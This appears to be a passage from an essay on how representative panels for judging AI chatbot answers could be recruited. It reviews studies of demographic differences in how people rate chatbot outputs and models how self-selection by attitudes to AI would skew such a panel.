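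*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Yet people in the same group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

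The researchers then trained models on different groups' ratings. Those trained on ratings from liberals, White people and women scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on measures of toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, Black people and men, respectively. So the choice of raters affected the models, even though members of each group disagreed with one another. Technical choices had larger effects. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 50% more than taking a majority vote did.

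Age mattered most in the largest of these studies, by the survey company Prolific. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. But many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference could move them several places.

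Ethnicity mattered more for judgements of harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found significant differences between ethnic groups in how harmful people considered AI-generated images, and weaker differences between age groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used DICES to test whether language models could stand in for human raters. Four models passed when the test used all the raters, but three of them failed when it used only the Latino raters.

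These findings justify demographic quotas on a panel that judges AI answers, especially when an answer concerns a particular group, but they do not show that such quotas balance attitudes to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that those attitudes matter too. When participants checked AI-generated labels on tables of emissions data, those who disliked AI corrected the labels more often and were more accurate overall, though they also made more unnecessary corrections. More than half of the participants had not answered the attitude questions, so the comparison may not hold for everyone. Attitudes could easily have more influence when people judge what a chatbot ought to do than they did in this task, which had right answers.

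### A panel on AI with different rates of volunteering

It is unclear how much attitudes to AI affect who takes part in consultations. The table below uses the selection formula to show what would happen if people with each opinion in the Annenberg results were more or less likely to volunteer than everyone else. The volunteering rates are hypothetical.

| Volunteering rate, relative to everyone else | Volunteers who think AI will be bad for the US (public: 39%) | Volunteers who think there is too little regulation (public: 68%) |
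|---|---|---|
| One-third | 18% | 41% |
| Half | 24% | 52% |
| Equal | 39% | 68% |
| 1.5 times | 49% | 76% |
| Twice | 56% | 81% |
| Three times | 66% | 86% |

Pessimists would become a majority if they volunteered at about 1.6 times the rate of other people. The comparable ratios were between 1.3 and 1.9 in most of the deliberative polls described earlier, so that much self-selection would not be unusual. The majority for more regulation is less sensitive to self-selection, since it would disappear only if its supporters volunteered at less than half the rate of everyone else.

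Demographic quotas would barely reduce the skew that arises when people with one view on AI volunteer more readily. Suppose the public is half Democrats and half Republicans, with the views found in the Annenberg survey, and people who want more AI regulation volunteer at twice the rate of everyone else. They would make up 69% of the public but 81.7% of the volunteers. A perfect party quota would lower their share of the panel to 81.2%, removing about half a point of the nearly 13-point skew.

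A quota for AI use would help if people's use of AI affected how likely they were to volunteer. If heavy users volunteered at three times the rate of non-users, and light users at 1.5 times, the share of pessimists would fall from 39% to about 36%, and the quota would bring it back to 39%. But if pessimists volunteered at twice the rate of others with the same level of use, they would make up about 56% of a panel that met the quota.

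As with assisted dying, people at both extremes might be keen to attend. In the Annenberg survey, 18% expected AI to be good for the country, 39% expected it to be bad, 35% expected an equal mix and 8% were unsure. If optimists and pessimists both volunteered at twice the rate of everyone else, half the panel would be pessimists and 23% optimists. The ratio of pessimists to optimists would match the public's, but the share expecting an equal mix would drop from 35% to 22%.

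### What carries over from climate panels

The climate evidence is a good reason to doubt that demographic quotas will balance opinions on AI. In the British simulation, even party predicted climate concern poorly, and in the United States party is barely related to concern about AI. If an invitation mentions AI, people could also decide whether to accept based on their opinions of it, as they do with climate invitations.

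The direction of the skew is much less certain. People worried about climate change volunteered most readily, but people worried about AI may lack interest in it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults never used chatbots, and six in ten of those gave lack of interest as a major reason. Non-users also tend to be more pessimistic about AI. If they ignore invitations, an AI panel could be too optimistic, even if some committed critics attend.

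Opinions on AI may also be less settled. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. The correlation between the same people's two answers was 0.55. Some of that instability is noise in how people answer, but an attitude quota's target could still go out of date between the survey and the first meeting.

The hardest problem is that AI raises many separate questions. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one, compared with 6% and 69% for privacy and data security. A quota for overall optimism would not necessarily give a panel the right mix of views on either subject, let alone on whether a chatbot should discuss abortion or pretend to be human.

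People agree so widely on some questions about AI that a panel needs no quota for them. When Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of different qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, so self-selection would skew a panel's views on them very little. But the importance of a chatbot reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely across the scale, so the choice of members could matter a great deal on that question.

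If organisers replaced an attitude quota with one for frequency of AI use, people could report their use easily, but the target would be hard to set. In the summer Annenberg survey, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month. YouGov's figures imply that about 37% had never used it, and Gottfried and colleagues found that about half never used chatbots. The surveys define AI differently, and many people use it without noticing, for example in search results. An organiser would therefore have to copy one survey's question exactly onto the registration form.

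Asking volunteers to judge a few example answers might work better. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into just two groups by the values their earlier ratings implied, and these groups kept 60% of the information those ratings provided for predicting new ones. An organiser could balance such groups on a panel, but would first need to have a sample of the public judge the same answers to learn how many seats each group should get.
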